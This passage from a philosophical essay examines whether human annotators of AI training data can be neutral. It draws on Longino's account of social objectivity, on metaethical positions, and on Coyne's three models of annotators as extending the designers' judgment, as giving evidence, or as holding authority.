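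Munir and colleagues built on this work and included a comparison group of annotators who had not first talked to the chatbot. They analysed 240 of the explanations that both groups gave for their ratings. Among annotators who had talked to the chatbot, 51% of explanations appealed to the annotator's own experience, group or familiarity with such talk, compared with 21% in the comparison group. Another difference was that 13% relied only on the literal wording, compared with 41%. The annotators who had talked to the chatbot were no more hesitant, since 71% committed to a single reading, compared with 64% in the other group.

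After annotators thought about their own position, their average harm rating for posts about gender hardly moved, but the ratings spread out, which suggests that people had shifted in opposite directions. Some annotators used their background to argue that a post was harmless. The conversations probably affected more than the wording of explanations, since the ratings changed too. But the explanations may still have changed more than the reasoning behind them, because people who have just talked about their lives will naturally bring them up.

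Arzberger and colleagues write that objectivity can't be a workable ideal for judgments about values, but they also say that their participants gained objectivity in Harding's sense. These claims are compatible only if the objectivity they reject is the kind that requires judging from no standpoint. One of their cases supports this reading. A participant first rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed on reflection that it asked for native English speakers and so shut out people who had learned the language perfectly. She still judged from her own standpoint, but she now took account of something she had missed.

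### Does it follow that no judgment is better than another?

Suppose three annotators have biases of 0.1, 1 and 3 points towards long answers, and the short answer is better by 1 point. They pick the short one 71%, 50% and 12% of the time, compared with 73% for someone with no bias. None of the three is neutral, but a developer who treated them as equally good judges would be seriously mistaken. The lack of a wholly neutral annotator would make all judgments equally good only if all departures from neutrality were equally large or equally harmful, and there is no reason to believe they are.

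The inference that no judgment is better than another also undermines the arguments of the people most likely to use it. Their complaint that majority voting silences dialect speakers would be no better than the view that it treats those speakers fairly.

A more careful critic can accept that biases differ in size but ask who measures them. In the example, the short answer was better by 1 point by stipulation, but in real data somebody has to supply that standard from a position of their own. This objection has force, but we can often compare two annotators without a complete standard. Ana and Ben act as if length were worth 1.5 and 0.5 points respectively. Ben is closer to the truth if length is worth less than 1 point, and Ana is closer if it is worth more. People who put its value between 0 and 0.8 can therefore agree that Ben is less biased, even though they disagree about how biased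 he is. If some of them put it at 1.2, they will no longer all agree.

Annotators can also fail by their own standards. If someone says that names shouldn't matter but prefers an answer signed by a man to the same answer signed by a woman, we can identify the inconsistency without a neutral judge.

Some questions, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, have answers that don't depend on who judges them. Annotators' backgrounds still affect how likely they are to know the answer, which is why developers send medical questions to doctors. Fleisig and colleagues argue that lived experience can be expertise in the same way, although developers rarely recruit for it. Whether a sentence in the dialect is grammatical is a matter of fact, and the five dialect speakers can judge it better than the other 95. They are also less detached, because they have a stake in the matter and are probably fond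 of their dialect.

Annotators' perspectives can differ even on factual questions. Fleisig and colleagues cite Venezuelan workers whose image labels were counted as errors because some Spanish words cover a slightly different range of objects from their English translations. Such a dispute ends once the developer specifies what the word should cover. To check that annotators are paying attention, Fleisig and colleagues suggest using only items on which nobody could reasonably disagree.

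### Objectivity as something a community has

The philosopher Helen Longino gives an account of objectivity that doesn't require any individual to be neutral. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argues that evidence supports a conclusion only together with background assumptions. A scientist can't easily check assumptions that seem too obvious to mention, but someone who doesn't share them can. Longino therefore treats objectivity as a matter of degree, and as a property of communities that expose their members' assumptions to criticism. She says such a community needs recognised places for criticism, members who change their views in response to it, public standards that critics can appeal to, and enough equality that a criticism doesn't fail just because of who made it.

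By these conditions, a large and varied pool of annotators isn't yet an objective community, because people who work alone and never see each other's reasons can't criticise each other's assumptions. Averaging their votes cancels some opposing biases, but no one learns that the dialect has a grammar. Munir and colleagues came somewhat closer by showing participants other people's ratings of the same posts, with the reasons for them, and asking what in their own background explained the difference. They did this after the ratings were finished, so no one's criticism could change a label.

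Letting annotators discuss cases involves a trade-off, because the jury theorem relies on independent votes and people who discuss a case may start to make the same mistakes. One solution is to collect private judgments first, ask again after the discussion, and keep both sets. Equality between annotators and developers is harder to arrange. An annotator who depends on the developer for pay is unlikely to tell the developer that the guidelines are prejudiced, and when staff answer annotators' questions, corrections mostly go from staff to annotators.

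A community can meet all of Longino's conditions and still be wrong, for instance if nobody in it has met a dialect speaker. Her account gives a reason to trust some groups of judges more than others and to look for critics from outside. It doesn't guarantee that those groups will find the truth, or settle whether there are truths about values.

### What a value judgment could be biased against

Kelly holds that bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. If so, a judgment about values can be biased only if there is a genuine norm for it to depart from. Philosophers who study what moral claims are about disagree over whether such norms exist, and their main positions have different consequences for annotators. Suppose that every annotator and user, including those who speak the dialect, believed that the dialect has no place in a serious answer. Could they all be biased?

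A moral realist can hold that an annotator can be neutral. On this view, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so a whole society may be mistaken about what respect for dialect speakers requires. A neutral annotator would be one whose errors about these truths didn't lean in any direction. The developer would still lack a set of correct answers to check annotators against, because realism is a view about whether moral facts exist, not about who knows them. It therefore doesn't justify designers in assuming that their own opinions are the facts.

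Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would accept under some suitable procedure. In the best-known version, John Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. On this account, a community could be unanimous and still biased, if its members would give up their view under the procedure. People who didn't know whether they would turn out to speak the dialect might well refuse a rule that excluded it. The outcome depends on what the participants know and which interests they have. Someone has to decide both, and if prejudice affects those decisions, the result will still look impartial.

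Firth's theory resembles constructivism because it makes rightness depend on an idealised judge. On his view, the community is biased if an ideal observer would disapprove of its rule. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory as an explanation of how people can genuinely disagree about morality. On this account, two people who disagree about whether something is disrespectful contradict each other because both are making claims about how the same observer would react. If "This is disrespectful" meant only "I disapprove of this", each would be reporting their own feelings, and both could be right.

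Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a culture or a person. On this view, no outside standard can make the unanimous community biased. Its members can still count as biased under the community's own standards, for instance if they believe in treating people according to merit and have never noticed that their dislike of the dialect conflicts with this. In the actual example, where five annotators choose the dialect every time, a relativist can say that the 95 are right by their standards and the five by theirs. The developer has to serve both groups with one model, and relativism doesn't determine whose standards it should follow.

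Relativism doesn't imply that everyone's judgments deserve equal weight. The principle that every annotator's values should count equally is itself a moral claim, and relativists would say that it holds only for people whose standards include it. The same is true of the demand that developers tolerate every view.

A developer can do a good deal without choosing between these positions. All of them imply that a judgment should be reviewed if it rests on a factual mistake or contradicts the annotator's own principles. Under any of them, data can also be statistically biased relative to a population's preferences, because what people prefer is an ordinary fact. The positions differ on preferences that are well informed, consistent and almost universal, and more data from the same people could not settle that difference.

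### What the annotator is there to do

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne approaches the problem by distinguishing three roles for annotators, which developers often mix without noticing.

Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. Researchers at OpenAI took this approach in a 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. They wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they used agreement with their own judgments to choose annotators. Designers who use annotators this way can overrule any judgment they think is wrong.

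Annotators may instead provide *evidence*, which designers would be irrational to ignore. The evidence can concern a fact, such as whether an answer is accurate, or the views of a community, such as what it finds offensive. Researchers at Anthropic leaned towards treating annotators this way in 2022, when they let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and chose them mainly for the quality of their conversations.

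Annotators may instead exercise *authority*, meaning that their judgment gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, even if it isn't the best answer, much as a legislature's vote does. According to Coyne, no single annotator has this authority, but a group might if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by its decisions. He classes jury learning as an exercise of authority because its operator decides which groups should determine the verdict.

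Each role suits a different question to the annotator, and each changes what neutrality would mean:

| Role | A question that suits it | What a neutral annotator would do | Is a personal leaning a defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | Apply the designers' standard without adding another | Yes, even if the annotator's own standard is better |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, is this true? | Make no errors that lean one way | Yes, if it distorts the answer |
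| Evidence about a community's views | Would most people here find this offensive? | Report the community's view, whatever their own | Yes, if they mistake their own view for everyone's |
| Authority | Should the system be able to produce this? | Nothing special; fairness lies in how the developer selects people and counts votes | No, within reasonable limits |

A developer can also learn about a community by asking a representative sample of its members for their own views. These members don't need to be neutral, because the developer wants to measure their leanings. But the sample is biased if it leaves out some groups.

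The votes on the dialect mean different things depending on the annotators' role. If company policy is to answer users in their own dialect, the 95 annotators have applied it badly. If the question is whether the dialect version is grammatical, the developer should listen to the five who speak it. If the developer wants to know what the public prefers and the pool is representative, the answer is that the dialect version wins 31% of the time, and there is nothing to correct. If the annotators have authority, the majority may be entitled to decide, although Coyne leaves open whether fairness calls for giving a minority extra weight.

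The make-up of the pool should also differ. Coyne distinguishes a representative pool, which matches the population, from a diverse one, which contains many relevant differences. Five dialect speakers in a hundred may be right for measuring public opinion or giving the public a say. But a developer trying to discover how an answer could hurt dialect speakers would want many more of them. On the extension model, neither representativeness nor diversity matters, and Coyne expects the pool to resemble the designers.

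For Coyne, a developer's choice between the roles depends mainly on what kind of standard the question has, which he calls "effectively a metaethical question". He recommends treating annotators' judgments as evidence about facts for a medication dose, and as evidence about community views for offensive language. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the question, he rules out the evidence role, which leaves extension or authority. He favours extension for tone, partly because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound, and authority for politically contested topics. A developer would then run separate annotation processes for different qualities instead of asking one group which answer is better overall.

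This classification already depends on contested moral views. Coyne treats questions about offensiveness as having no objective answer beyond the community's standards, but a moral realist could reply that a community may be wrong about what degrades people. His example of a political topic is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the result is a fact but would let the public decide whether the model should refuse. Someone who thinks a model should tell its users the truth would object that the public shouldn't be able to vote to withhold it.

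Authority also requires more independence than annotators usually have. They work for the developer, who writes the question and can end the contract. Coyne replies that governments create agencies to supervise the government itself, so a company could in principle pay annotators and still leave them independent. It would then have to stop dismissing annotators who disagree with it. A company can't select annotators for agreement with its own staff and also present their votes as the public's decision. Coyne warns that doing so would make the annotators seem responsible for harmful answers, when the company had kept most of the control.
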